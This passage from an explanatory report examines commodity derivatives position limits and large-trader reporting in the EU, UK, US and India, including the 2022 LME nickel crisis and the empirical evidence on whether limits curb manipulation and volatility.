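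The main gap was in energy. Gas and electricity contracts that had to end in delivery were exempt if they traded on an "organised trading facility", a type of venue with lighter rules than an exchange.

National regulators set the limits under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/591* (2017), starting from a baseline and adjusting it for factors such as market volatility. The baseline was usually 25 percent of deliverable supply in the spot month and 25 percent of open interest in other months. For heavily traded food contracts, the spot-month baseline was 20 percent. The final limit normally had to fall between 5 and 35 percent.

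Suppose an industrial metal contract has open interest of 400,000 lots (a lot is one contract), and the deliverable supply would fill 160,000 lots.

| Period | Starting figure | Baseline limit | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot month | Deliverable supply of 160,000 lots | 40,000 | 8,000 to 56,000 |
| Other months | Open interest of 400,000 lots | 100,000 | 20,000 to 140,000 |

For the same open interest, the CFTC's current formula for nine farm contracts gives a limit of 13,750, which is lower than even the strictest limit a European regulator could normally choose for the other months. So although the EU regime was unusually broad, it was not especially tight for large contracts.

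Some spot-month limits had no effect. If a commodity's deliverable supply would fill 200,000 lots and traders hold only 8,000 in the spot month, the lowest permitted limit is 10,000 lots, more than all traders hold combined. ESMA acknowledged the problem but noted that such a market may not need a limit, because sellers have plenty to deliver.

### Why small contracts suffered most

A new or thinly traded contract got a fixed limit of 2,500 lots as long as its total open interest did not exceed 10,000. Even though this was at least a quarter of the open interest, it could still be too tight, because new contracts usually start with a few large traders, and often a single bank takes the other side of most trades.

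Suppose ten manufacturers each want to sell 400 lots of a new contract to hedge their stocks, and one bank is willing to buy. The manufacturers can apply for exemptions, but the bank can't, so it has to stop at 2,500 lots. Unless someone else buys the other 1,500, some of the manufacturers' stocks stay unhedged. If no buyer has an exemption, the contract needs at least five buyers to outgrow the fixed limit, but traders are reluctant to join a market with only one buyer. Even a contract that had outgrown the limit had to wait for the national regulator to set a new one.

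Exchanges and traders told ESMA that this was happening. Some banks had stopped offering to trade in small contracts for fear of breaching the limit, and others had to cut their positions, which reduced open interest further. FESE's *Response to the ESMA Consultation Paper on MiFID II Position Limits* (2020), from the federation of European exchanges, accepted that the limits had worked reasonably well for established benchmark contracts but criticised their effect on new and illiquid ones. Exchanges had a reason to exaggerate because they earn fees from new contracts, but the arithmetic supports their complaint.

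The method also favoured exchanges that were already large. If two exchanges list nearly the same contract, one with open interest of 200,000 lots and the other with 40,000, the baseline limits for the other months are 50,000 and 10,000 lots. A trader who wants a big position has to use the larger exchange, which makes it grow further. MiFID II provided for a single limit when the "same" contract traded in several countries, but the definition of "same" was so strict that regulators had not found any pair of contracts that met it.

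Securities that track a commodity price fitted the method even less well. The issuing bank holds the entire issue on the first day, so capping its share makes little sense. The fixed limit for small issues was 2.5 million securities, and some banks reportedly kept their issues below that size to avoid the rules.

### What ESMA concluded in 2020

ESMA first asked for evidence in May 2019 and received 26 responses. Most respondents thought the limits did little or nothing to prevent market abuse, since a trader can manipulate a price with a small position. They thought limits were useful mainly against squeezes just before delivery.

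In its final report of 1 April 2020, ESMA largely agreed. It accepted that limits "on their own have little impact on market integrity", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA proposes amendments to MiFID II commodity derivatives regime* (2020), but still saw some use for them against dominant traders. It also thought daily position reports and records of individual trades could help regulators spot abuse.

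ESMA was less sympathetic to the critics on liquidity. Its figures showed that trading on EU venues grew in almost every class of commodity derivative between 2017 and 2018, the first year of the limits. Some exchanges said business had moved to private OTC contracts. OTC gas trading had increased, but gas trading on exchanges had grown by a similar amount. In its final report, ESMA said it had found no evidence of a shift to OTC trading that needed a response.

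These figures show that the limits did not cause a general collapse in trading, but little else. They compare only two years, and the totals mostly reflect large contracts that nobody said were in trouble. Growth was strongest in gas, electricity and emission allowances, and the limits didn't apply to emission allowances. Trading in farm contracts fell slightly, but one small decline could have many causes.

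The totals could also miss contracts that moved out of the EU before 2018. Respondents said one major exchange operator had moved a sizeable number of contracts to its American affiliates shortly before the rules took effect. They blamed the limits, but trading outside the EU had the further advantage of not counting when regulators decided whether a commodity firm needed a licence as an investment firm.

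ESMA proposed to concentrate the limits on the most important contracts, those mature enough to influence the price of the commodity or of other derivatives. It had also considered a narrower change that would have exempted new contracts from limits for a year and raised the maximum limit for illiquid ones to 50 percent.

### The limits that survived

Legislators chose the broader change in 2021, as part of a package to help markets recover from the pandemic. Since then, limits have applied to all agricultural contracts but only to "critical or significant" contracts in other commodities, meaning those whose open interest averages at least 300,000 lots over a year.

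The amendment also let a financial firm within a mainly commercial group claim the hedging exemption, and it exempted positions that a trader takes to meet a duty to provide liquidity on a trading venue. The second exemption now protects some of the banks that had risked breaching the limit in small markets.

Problems with small contracts don't explain a threshold as high as 300,000 lots. ESMA's narrower proposal would have treated a contract as liquid once it passed 20,000. The fixed limit of 2,500 lots did not threaten a metal contract with open interest of 250,000, but that contract lost its position limit as well. The argument for exempting it is that limits do the most good in benchmark contracts, but smaller markets are usually easier to dominate.

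Exchanges still have to monitor the uncapped contracts. They can ask why a trader holds a position, order the trader to reduce it and, in some cases, make the trader sell back into the market. For contracts that can end in delivery, they must also set accountability levels. So the EU now relies on exchanges' judgment for most energy and metals contracts, much as American regulators relied on NYMEX to deal with Amaranth.

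A new method replaced the old one in August 2022. It removed the limits on securities that track a commodity price and changed the spot-month baseline for contracts whose deliverable supply is much larger than their open interest. According to the Council of the European Union, regulators should now start from 25 percent of open interest for these contracts. In the earlier example of 8,000 open lots, the baseline falls from 50,000 lots to 2,000.

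### The Commission's verdict in 2026

By May 2026 only three kinds of non-agricultural contract had a position limit, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Two are for natural gas, at the Dutch hub TTF and the German hub THE, and both trade on two competing exchanges, ICE Endex and EEX. The third is for German electricity and trades on EEX.

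The European Commission called the original regime "overly restrictive" and the current one adequate. It found no strong evidence for tightening or loosening the limits and no urgent need for substantive change. It had consulted 94 organisations and individuals, 67 of them from industry, and a strong majority supported the current limits. Several said the wider hedging exemption had been particularly useful during the energy crisis.

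The Commission also looked at daily positions in TTF gas. Some traders came close to the limit, but each time their positions shrank before exceeding it. The Commission took this as proof that the limits work and are at the right level. This pattern suggests that traders respect the limits, but they would probably also respect a limit that was far too strict or only slightly below the size at which a position becomes dangerous.

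Its other figure is the combined share of the ten largest holders of long TTF positions, which fell from about 50 percent in July 2022 to about 35 percent at the end of 2024. The Commission thinks limits can help prevent concentration. But TTF limits applied throughout that period, which began in the middle of a gas crisis, so calmer trading could explain the fall. Ten traders who together hold half the market average 5 percent each, far below the baseline limit of 25 percent, at which four traders could hold the whole market.

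The Commission rejected separate limits for different types of trader, an idea from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Almost all respondents opposed it too.

A trader near the limit on an EU exchange may be able to buy an equivalent contract outside the EU, and the law is unclear on whether that position counts toward the limit. The Commission has proposed to settle this by counting such positions for EU investment firms and their clients. ACER (2025), the EU agency for energy regulators, had also recommended counting positions on exchanges outside the EU, along with forwards and OTC contracts. ESMA went further in 2025 and asked for limits on the exempt energy contracts, because it considers their risks exactly the same.

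### Britain gives the job to exchanges

The UK inherited the MiFID II limits when it left the EU. Since 6 July 2026, the limits have applied to 14 critical contracts and to contracts related to them. Including related contracts makes it harder for a trader to get around a limit by buying a close substitute. On the same date, trading venues took over setting the limits from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's market regulator.

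Venues must also set accountability thresholds, which work like the accountability levels on American exchanges and let a venue act before a trader reaches the limit.

The reform is stricter about hedgers. When a venue exempts a hedger from a limit, it must consider setting a ceiling on the exempt position. FIA's *Energy traders, policy experts discuss diverging EU, UK commodity derivatives rules* (2025), a report on an industry conference, quotes a lawyer who attributes this requirement to the London Metal Exchange's nickel crisis of 2022. The ceiling brings the UK closer to the United States, where exempt hedgers normally get a higher limit instead of no limit. Companies that the FCA had already exempted had to apply to the venues for new exemptions before July 2026.

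The FCA decided that venues can ask traders for their related OTC positions when those positions threaten orderly trading, rather than making traders report them all.

### Should an exchange set its own limits?

In June, *EU lags UK on commodity position limits* (Tunstead, 2026) reported that RWE, a large German energy company, had urged the EU to follow the British example and give trading venues the power to set limits. RWE also trades energy, so it would have to obey whatever limits the venues chose.

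The exchanges had made the case for the British approach two years earlier. FESE (2024) told the FCA that trading venues are "best placed" for the job and had run sophisticated systems for managing positions before MiFID II. It also advised caution over the criteria that the FCA planned to make venues consider. Exchanges follow their own markets every day and could presumably adjust a limit faster than a national regulator that has to consult ESMA. Slow adjustment was one of the faults of the 2018 regime.

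In 2025 ESMA argued against letting exchanges set the limits. It thinks the current division of work is clear and efficient, since national regulators already talk to the exchange before they set a limit. Its main objection is that an exchange could end up setting the limit for a competitor, because EU law now provides for a single limit when two exchanges trade contracts with the same characteristics. If ICE Endex set the limit for TTF gas, for example, it would also decide how much customers of its rival, EEX, could hold. ESMA considers this a task for a public authority. It added that the UK doesn't have this problem, because no two British venues compete in the same capped contract.

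This is a good reason for public authorities to keep setting the two gas limits, but it applies to few other contracts. German electricity has a limit on only one exchange, and Euronext's Matif market handles 99 percent of EU trading in agricultural derivatives, according to ESMA. For those contracts, a better objection to letting exchanges set the limits is that they earn fees from the large traders they are supposed to restrain. This objection also applies in Britain.

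The Commission sided with ESMA on setting limits but is open to letting exchanges process requests for exemptions. In its consultation, 57 percent of respondents favoured this change because they found the current procedure burdensome. Five trading venues and two exchange associations opposed it, so exchanges are less united in wanting these powers than RWE's appeal might suggest.

### India doubles its limits

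India's regulator has also loosened its limits, but by raising them. On 9 September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) doubled the amount of an agricultural commodity that one client may hold through derivatives, Business Standard reported. Market participants had asked for a review of the old limits, which SEBI set in 2017.

| Category | Old limit, share of deliverable supply | New limit |
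|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1% | 2% |
| Narrow | 0.5% | 1% |
| Sensitive | 0.25% | 0.5% |

SEBI also made it easier for crops to qualify as broad commodities. A crop not classed as sensitive now needs an average deliverable supply of either 1 million tonnes or 50 billion rupees, instead of both. A crop that moves from narrow to broad keeps a limit of 1 percent for a year. If the exchange then approves the full 2 percent, traders can hold four times as much of the crop as before the reform.

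SEBI's new limits still look far stricter than European ones. If a broad crop has a deliverable supply of 2 million tonnes, one client may hold 40,000 tonnes. The EU's original 20 percent baseline for food would have allowed 400,000 tonnes in the spot month. But the two percentages may apply to different measures of supply. A threshold of 1 million tonnes suggests that SEBI counts most of a national crop, while a European or American estimate may include only what sellers could deliver under the contract.

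SEBI was lenient about fines. Suppose a client holds 45,000 tonnes of that crop for a day, when the price is 50,000 rupees a tonne. The 5,000 tonnes over the limit are worth 250 million rupees. SEBI's formula sets the penalty at 2 percent, or 5 million rupees, but the new rules cap it at 200,000. If the price rises by 1 percent, the client makes 2.5 million rupees on the excess alone.

The fine is therefore a weak deterrent, and enforcement depends mostly on the exchange. The broker has until the next trading day to bring the position back within the limit. After that, the exchange can close the excess without further notice.

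## What can large-trader reporting see, and what does it miss?

An exchange can order a trader to cut a position only if it knows how large the position is and who holds it. The CFTC gets daily reports on large futures positions in the United States. In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange could see only part of the short positions behind a surge in the price of nickel, and it closed the market for eight days and cancelled a morning's trades.

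### How the CFTC adds up a trader's positions

Brokers' daily reports to the CFTC cover only customers whose position in one contract month has reached the reportable level, which the agency sets for each commodity. Suppose the level is 150 contracts. A customer with 160 July wheat contracts at one broker would appear in that broker's report, but a customer with 100 at each of five brokers would appear in none, despite holding 500 in total. This gap matters little for very large positions. A trader would need 130 brokers to hide 19,300 July contracts, the present limit for Chicago wheat outside the spot month.

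To link accounts at different brokers, the CFTC also requires large traders to state on Form 40 who owns their positions and who controls the trading. According to the law firm Dechert (2026), a trader may have to file the form after trading as few as 50 futures contracts in a day.

Suppose three companies are long 500, 450 and 400 July wheat contracts at three brokers, and their forms show that one person directs trading for all three companies. Together they hold 1,350 contracts, more than the 1,200 that one trader may hold in the spot month.

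If it is still May, nobody has broken that limit. But a supervisor can already ask how the person plans to get below 1,200, compare the position with the stocks of deliverable wheat, and alert the exchange. If stocks are unusually low, the supervisor can also question a position of 1,000 contracts, even though the fixed limit would allow it. The CFTC can make a "special call", a formal demand for more information.

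The agency also gave brokers until June 2026 to replace an old reporting format based on 80-character records, according to RegAlert's *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024). Newer formats can describe more complex contracts.

The public sees much less than the CFTC does. The agency's weekly Commitments of Traders report shows the combined positions of broad groups, such as commodity businesses and funds, without naming any trader.

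### What the LME could see

An OTC position can affect an exchange without appearing there under its owner's name. Suppose a producer sells 10,000 lots of nickel (60,000 tonnes) to five banks through OTC contracts, 2,000 lots to each. The banks would lose money if the price fell, so each sells 2,000 lots on the LME to protect itself. The exchange sees five banks with moderate short positions, but not the producer, which has to pay all five if the price rises.

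The LME hired the consultancy Oliver Wyman to review the nickel crisis, and the Reuters columnist Home (2023) summarised its findings. By February 2022 four traders each had a short position of 13,000 to 24,000 lots (78,000 to 144,000 tonnes), so together they were short at least 312,000 tonnes. LME warehouses held about 80,000 tonnes when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and more than half of that was already awaiting removal.

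Of the ten largest short positions, only two were entirely on the exchange. Three were entirely over the counter (OTC), and the other five averaged 52 percent OTC. Nine of the ten were spread over several brokers, and one trader used as many as twelve.

The best-known short seller was Tsingshan, a large Chinese metals company. About 80 percent of its short position was in OTC contracts that nobody had reported to the LME's clearing house, according to the US Office of Financial Research's *Lessons from Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022* (2025). If Tsingshan held 24,000 lots, the top of the range, the clearing house would have known of fewer than 5,000.

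LME managers told Oliver Wyman that they tended to assume a trader's large position on the exchange was its whole position. The incomplete data therefore gave them false confidence.

The LME said in 2025 that in 2021 it had considered collecting data on over-the-counter (OTC) positions, but dropped the idea after market participants objected that they already reported these positions to other bodies, including regulators. The LME, which had to keep the nickel market orderly, therefore lacked records of these trades, though other authorities probably had records of at least some of them.

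### Twenty-nine hours in the nickel market

The prices below are for the LME's main nickel contract, which is for delivery in three months. They come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), which records the British regulator's penalty against the exchange.

| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 1:00 a.m. | Just under $30,000 | Electronic trading opens |
| 7:16 a.m. | $37,000 | The morning's margin calls reach a record $5.1 billion |
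| 1:14 p.m. | $46,850 | Managers discuss a suspension during the day but decide to wait |
| 6:59 p.m. | $50,300 | Electronic trading closes |
| 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the automatic price controls |
| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 | The price keeps rising |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 | The price has fallen back |
| 8:15 a.m. | | The LME suspends trading |

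The rise of about $20,000 a tonne on 7 March alone cost a trader who was short 144,000 tonnes roughly $2.9 billion. In the days before 8 March, OTC clients had already failed to pay more than $1 billion in margin calls. Short sellers could limit their losses only by buying, which pushed the price up further.

They bought back 11,500 lots on 7 March but only 1,400 the next morning, because hardly anyone was selling. By then each lot bought raised the price by an average of $250. Two buyers were chasing the price up, and it peaked when both backed off at the same time. A financial firm with almost no previous nickel position had also bought 2,000 lots on 7 March, about 13 percent of the day's net buying. That was tiny next to the large short positions, but it mattered because there were so few sellers.

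At a price of $80,000, the LME's members would have faced margin calls of about $20 billion, and the FCA thinks several would probably have defaulted. The LME cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. This protected the members but took away the gains of anyone who had sold at the high prices that morning. Two of the firms that lost out, Elliott and Jane Street, challenged the decision, but the High Court ruled it lawful, according to Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*.

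### Hidden positions and unread emails

The FCA, which fined the LME £9.2 million, agreed that the exchange couldn't see the large OTC positions and that their interaction with the LME's market was the largest driver of the price swings. The FCA's agreement matters because the LME had an obvious reason to blame positions it couldn't see.

The exchange was fined for weak controls and poor training. Its "price bands" rejected orders too far from recent prices, but managers had taught staff to treat them mainly as protection against typing errors and faulty algorithms. The Hong Kong team therefore saw its job as letting genuine orders through. It sent routine emails about the rising price to addresses that nobody monitored overnight. A board member noticed the rise on his phone at about 5:30 a.m. A complete list of OTC positions would have made little difference at that hour, because no one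 with the power to suspend trading was on duty.

The list would have been much more useful earlier, for example in January 2022, when the LME could have pressed the holders of large short positions to reduce them while there were still willing sellers. Oliver Wyman concluded that these positions existed partly because the LME could not identify and deal with them as they grew, according to City A.M.'s *Long-awaited report delivers damning verdict on LME nickel chaos*.

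The LME has required reports of OTC positions since July 2022 and now collects them weekly. According to the South China Morning Post, Oliver Wyman suggested that brokers tell the exchange when a client's position passes a set size or when the client misses a significant margin call. Reports of missed margin calls would be valuable because a position of any size can be dangerous if its owner has run out of cash. Two of the large nickel positions were big relative to their owners' finances.

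The FCA lets exchanges ask for related OTC positions. It can also intervene in OTC markets itself, and the British government plans to make it easier for the FCA to order a trader to reduce an OTC position.

### Can a supervisor work out positions from the price?

Zimbidis and Sircar (2026), in *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze*, model what happens when some traders can't make or take delivery and have to close their contracts. They call the size of this imbalance ε (epsilon):

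ε = (difference between these traders' long and short positions) ÷ (open interest)

If open interest is 100,000 contracts and the traders who can't deliver are short 60,000 and long 20,000, they are net short 40,000, so ε is 0.4. They have to buy those 40,000 contracts from people who are free to wait.

The cost of getting out depends on the futures price, and the price rises with that cost. In a squeeze on short sellers, the model gives a simple result for the end of the contract's life, if interest is ignored:

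price distortion = ε ÷ (1 − ε) × (normal price − price for later delivery)

Suppose nickel for immediate delivery would normally cost $1,000 more than nickel for later delivery. The squeeze adds $1,000 to the price if ε is 0.5, and $9,000 if ε is 0.9. A supervisor who slightly underestimates a large imbalance can therefore badly underestimate how much the squeeze will raise the price.

Zimbidis and Sircar also work backwards from the nickel peak to an ε of about 0.93. This estimate rests on an assumed normal price of about $62,900 and an illustrative price for later delivery, not on a measurement of anyone's position. However, their formula gives about 0.84 with the inputs they list, a quarter of a year to delivery and 50 percent volatility. A supervisor can't tell from the price alone how many short sellers still have to buy.

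Market-wide totals show how many contracts traders closed, but not who was forced to close them. On 20 April 2020 the expiring US crude oil contract fell from about $17 a barrel to minus $37.63, and its open interest dropped by 88 percent. One forced seller was the Bank of China, which had sold retail investors an over-the-counter product linked to oil and bought futures to hedge it. A supervisor who saw only the bank's futures would not have known that it had to sell them that day.

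Even complete position reports don't show whether a trader can deliver. Some nickel producers had sold LME contracts to hedge nickel that was not pure enough to deliver. In a public report that groups traders by business, such a producer looks like a hedger with plenty of nickel, but in a squeeze it has to buy like any other short seller without deliverable metal.

### Europe wants more reports, the CFTC fewer

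In 2025, ESMA cited the nickel crisis when it asked for wider reporting in the EU. Exchanges there may ask about a trader's OTC contracts only if the terms are practically identical to those of the exchange's own contract. As with the American limits on swaps, a contract with a slightly different delivery date escapes this rule. ESMA wants exchanges to be able to ask about a broader set of related OTC contracts, and about contracts on foreign exchanges that can influence the price.

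It also calls for reports to name the final owner of a position, even when the chain of brokers and clients runs through firms outside the EU. For agricultural contracts and the most important other contracts, exchanges would have to assess whether they need OTC reports, either regularly or on request. National regulators could request the data but would not receive it every day. This would help most with positions like those in nickel, where traders spread their contracts over many banks.

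A smaller change took effect on 3 September 2026, when EU trading venues began sending their weekly position reports in a new technical format. Problems in testing had delayed it from April, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA confirms weekly commodity derivatives position reporting to go live* (2026). The new format doesn't change the reporting duty or give exchanges the powers over OTC positions that ESMA asked for.

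The CFTC, by contrast, ended routine reporting of physical commodity swap positions by clearing organisations, their members and swap dealers on 17 July 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 17, 2026)* (2026). It had introduced the reports in 2011, after Dodd-Frank required it to limit swap positions. Traders must still keep records and answer special calls for information, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC ends large trader reporting for commodity swaps* (2026).

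CFTC officials called the reports outdated, costly and a duplicate of what the agency gets from swap data repositories, which store records of swap trades. The officials also said they made limited use of the reports, FTF News reported. eCFR's *§ 20.9 Sunset provision* allowed the CFTC to end the reports only after finding that the repositories' data on positions would let it supervise the market effectively.

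The decision is reasonable if that finding is right, because a second copy of the same data adds little protection. But the data list individual trades, and someone still has to calculate positions from them. If a merchant makes 40 swaps with six dealers, then changes three and cancels one, that means adding up the results correctly and combining them with the merchant's futures. Staff's infrequent use of the reports is a weaker argument, because supervisors may need such data only in a crisis. LME traders also complained of duplication in 2021, but the LME could not see the other reports, whereas the CFTC receives the repositories' data.

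The CFTC also plans to make its existing relief on Form 40 part of its rules. The rules require traders to keep the form continuously up to date, but the relief lets them skip certain questions and update the form only when the agency asks. According to Dechert, some questions the agency added in 2014 confused traders, and constant updating is a burden.

The CFTC usually asks for a new form every two to three years. If a fund comes under another trader's control a month after filing, analysts could treat the two as independent for most of that time. CFTC staff don't routinely receive notices from companies that count their affiliates' positions separately, so they could easily miss the mistake. If traders had to report changes in ownership or control promptly but could leave their other answers until the next request, this would remove much of the paperwork without creating that risk.

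### When can reports replace a cap?

Reports can replace a cap if they cover a trader's whole position, identify the person behind it, and go to an authority that will order a reduction before anyone has broken a rule. The LME could not see traders' whole positions or reliably identify who was behind them. By the end of May 2006, NYMEX could see enough of Amaranth's position to act, but it did not order a reduction until August.

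A cap solves the problem of an authority that is reluctant to act, because exceeding it is a violation whatever the exchange thinks of the position, but it doesn't expose hidden positions. If the LME had capped nickel positions at 10,000 lots, a trader with 4,000 lots on the exchange and 16,000 with banks would have seemed well within the limit unless the cap also covered OTC contracts and somebody reported them. A regulator with poor data should therefore improve reporting before tightening the limit. A cap is more useful to a regulator that has good data but rarely acts on it.

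Large-trader reporting comes close to meeting the test for coverage in American futures. Whether it meets the test in commodity swaps now depends on how well the CFTC can work out traders' positions from the trade records in swap data repositories.

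## Do position limits reduce manipulation, volatility and price spikes?

Nobody has shown convincingly that position limits reduce manipulation, volatility or price spikes. The case is strongest for manipulation, though it depends more on arithmetic and a few well-documented squeezes than on statistics. Volatility has not clearly changed when regulators changed limits, and commodity prices have spiked in markets with and without limits.

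Much of the research cited on this question is about whether speculators as a group move prices, not about the effects of limits. Even if speculators as a group don't move prices, a limit could still stop one trader from squeezing a delivery. And a limit on each trader may not reduce speculators' combined buying, even if that buying does move prices.

### Manipulation is too rare to count

If squeezes are rare, comparing their number with and without position limits may not show whether the limits work. Suppose one contract expiry in 200 ends in a squeeze without limits, and limits halve that rate. In 25 commodities with five expiries a year each, a decade has 1,250 expiries. There would be about six squeezes in a decade without limits and three in a decade with them, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

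Researchers know only about the manipulations that authorities detect and pursue, so a fall in prosecutions after a new limit could mean that traders are behaving better or that prosecutors are doing less. Outside economists can't easily look for the missing cases, because American law restricts access to individual traders' positions.

Economists at the CFTC made this last point in an unfinished draft survey of the research. Conaway (2016) made the draft public in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review*. Conaway chaired the House Agriculture Committee, which oversees the agency. The draft lists few studies that measure the effects of limits, and the economists found none of the research compelling enough to settle the matter.

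A limit also fails if the largest trader is exempt from it. Soybeans had been under a federal limit since 1951, but Ferruzzi was exempt and could still build the position behind the 1989 squeeze.

The better argument for position limits is that a trader held to a quarter of the deliverable supply can't squeeze the market. Published studies disagree about how well limits prevent manipulation in practice. *Do Position Limits in Single Stock Derivatives Benefit Equity Markets?* (Panda, Parida and colleagues, 2025) cites some that conclude limits make manipulation harder and others that conclude they don't prevent it.

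### What happened to volatility when limits changed

The most direct American test is a memorandum by CFTC economists dated 21 August 2009. They found "little evidence" that moving a market from position limits to accountability levels, or changing the size of a limit, affected price volatility in energy or farm markets. They said that earlier studies agreed.

*An Update on the Debate over Commodity Futures Position Limits* (Till, 2013) quotes this conclusion but gives no sample, method or effect size. "Little evidence" could therefore mean that the effect was close to zero or that the test was too weak to detect it. The CFTC also let exchanges drop limits mainly in deep markets, so the result may only show that limits matter little where they are barely needed.

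Average volatility is also a poor measure of squeezes. If a squeeze distorts the price for two weeks once in ten years, a limit that prevents it will hardly change the ten-year average, although it may save short sellers a lot of money.

India made a sharper change in 2020, but to an unusual kind of cap. For each company whose shares have futures and options, the regulator SEBI limits the combined position of all traders to 20 percent of the freely traded shares or 30 times the average number traded daily in the previous month, whichever is lower. When the total reaches 95 percent of the limit, traders may only close positions until it falls to 80 percent.

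As COVID-19 lockdowns began in March 2020, SEBI lowered the trigger for a ban on new positions from 95 to 50 percent of a company's limit. If the limit was 20 million shares, the ban now began at 10 million instead of 19 million. This raised the number of days under a ban, added up across companies, from about 50 a month to about 90.

Panda and colleagues studied 79 companies that fell under such bans between January 2018 and September 2022. Volatility was lower in both the shares and the futures under the tighter trigger than before it, but so was liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Volatility and liquidity both fell further after SEBI restored the old trigger in November 2020.

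That last result makes it hard to credit the tighter trigger with calming the market, because some of the volatility should then have come back when SEBI removed it. The pandemic is a more likely cause of the changes, since the period before the tighter trigger included the first weeks of the market crash. The sample also contains only companies that reached a ban, so it has no comparison group of similar shares unaffected by SEBI's change. An earlier study of the same episode, by Chari and colleagues, suggested that the tighter trigger may even have raised volatility.

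According to Panda and colleagues, a 2015 study of futures on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, suggested that higher position limits improved the market's quality. But a stock index has no physical supply for a trader to corner, so the result is weak evidence about limits on wheat or nickel futures near delivery.

Studies of speculation in general mostly link it with steadier prices. Brunetti and Büyükşahin, then at the CFTC, concluded in 2009 that normal speculative trading lowers volatility. The agricultural economists Irwin and Sanders found mild evidence in 2011 that larger index-fund positions went with lower volatility in 12 farm and two energy markets. Till also cites a study by David Jacks, who compared commodity prices with and without futures markets between 1854 and 1990 and generally found more volatility without them.

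A plausible reason for this is that grain merchants can store more grain if they find speculators to take the price risk, and larger stocks soften the next shortage. But these studies concern speculators as a group, whereas a position limit restrains only the largest. One fund with half the wheat contracts makes the price less stable, even though a thousand funds that buy and sell for different reasons may steady it.

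### The options ban of 1936

The law that led to the first federal limits also made another test possible. On 15 June 1936 it banned options on grain futures in the United States, while London kept its options. Members of Congress blamed options for speculation and manipulation. Hoellmann and Iorgulescu (2025), in *Does Options Trading Matter for Risk Management?*, compared weekly wheat and corn futures prices in Chicago and London from 1934 to 1939.

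The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Chicago's volatility after the ban and subtracts the change in London's over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both cities equally, such as news about the world harvest.

| Period compared | Change in Chicago's volatility, relative to London | As a share of Chicago's earlier volatility |
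|---|---|---|
| 1936 | +0.66 | 24% |
| June 1935 to June 1937 | +0.52 | 17% |
| 1935 to 1937 | +0.54 | 17% |
| 1934 to 1938 | +0.10 | 3% |
| 1934 to 1939 | +0.04 | 1% |

Volatility rose in the short run after a restriction that was supposed to reduce it, and all three short-run increases are statistically significant. The two long-run increases are too small to distinguish from zero.

The first federal position limits can't explain why the increase vanished, because they took effect on 22 December 1938 and the increase is already absent from the comparison that stops about a week later, at the end of the year. Adding the first part of 1939 barely changes the estimate.

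The long-run average also combines two opposite changes. By Hoellmann and Iorgulescu's average volatilities, corn in Chicago became about 12 percent more volatile relative to London, while wheat became about 9 percent less volatile. It would be odd for the ban to affect the two grains in opposite ways. American corn prices rose sharply in July 1936, only weeks after the ban, and a local shock like that could be mistaken for an effect of the ban. Two grains and two cities provide little data to average out such shocks.

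Hoellmann and Iorgulescu also found that futures became a worse hedge after the ban. In a given week, the price of physical grain in Chicago moved about 44 percent as much as the futures price before the ban, and about 18 percent as much afterwards. This comparison doesn't include London, so other changes in Chicago could have contributed to the drop, including the new rules on reporting and manipulation that came with the 1936 Act.

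A ban on options is much broader than a position limit. It stopped everyone from using them, including farmers who relied on options to guarantee a minimum price. The study suggests that restrictions on speculation can backfire, but it doesn't measure the effect of a cap on the largest traders.

### Did index funds cause the price spikes of 2008?

Corn, soybean and wheat futures reached record prices in 2007 and 2008, and oil peaked in July 2008. The hedge fund manager Michael Masters, who testified at a U.S. Senate hearing, blamed index funds, which buy futures on a fixed basket of commodities and hold them whatever the price. He argued that their unprecedented buying had created huge bubbles in futures prices, which then spread to the prices of real food and fuel.

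The rise in grain prices counts against the view that position limits prevent spikes. Corn, soybeans and wheat had been under federal limits for decades, while oil had only accountability levels for most of a contract's life, yet prices soared in both kinds of market. A defender of limits could argue that the exemption for swap dealers left a large gap in the grain limits, but closing it would not have capped the funds' combined buying.

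The timing doesn't fit Masters's account well. Till cites CFTC data showing that index investment in oil fell between the end of 2007 and the end of June 2008, as the price approached its peak. CFTC staff also found that from January 2003 to October 2008, changes in oil prices tended to come before changes in traders' positions.

Sanders and Irwin (2014), in *The ‘Necessity’ of New Position Limits in Agricultural Futures Markets*, tested the claim with better data than most researchers had. A large investment company gave them the daily positions of its commodity index fund, including its swaps, for 1,176 trading days between October 2007 and May 2012. They found no link between these positions and daily percentage price changes in 13 American farm markets.

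The fund also had to "roll" its positions regularly by selling contracts close to expiry and buying later ones. If its trades moved prices, the contract it sold should have become cheaper relative to the one it bought. Sanders and Irwin found a consistent effect in the opposite direction.

Irwin and Sanders reported similar results for energy in a 2014 letter to the CFTC, *Position limits and Aggregation of Positions*. In tests on four energy markets, they generally found no link between changes in the fund's positions and later returns, even over long periods. They concluded that new limits on speculation were unnecessary.

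This is good evidence about an ordinary index fund, but the conclusion goes too far. On days when the fund's position changed in 2011, the average change was about 0.1 percent of a day's trading. The effect of trades that small would be hard to detect even if every contract moved the price a little. Sanders and Irwin reply that the fund was representative of the industry, and the quarterly changes in its position did closely follow those of all index funds. But that doesn't show that the funds bought on the same days, so a daily test of this fund's trades could still miss the effect of the industry's combined buying.

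The study also provides no evidence about traders who want to move the price. The fund did not want to take delivery of wheat and rolled its contracts beforehand, so it was not the kind of trader that spot-month limits are meant to stop.

### What a Granger test can and cannot show

Many studies of speculation, including Sanders and Irwin's, use a test named after the economist Clive Granger. It asks whether past changes in traders' positions help predict returns, beyond what past returns already predict. In its simplest form, the researcher estimates:

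today's return = a + b × (yesterday's return) + c × (yesterday's change in position) + error

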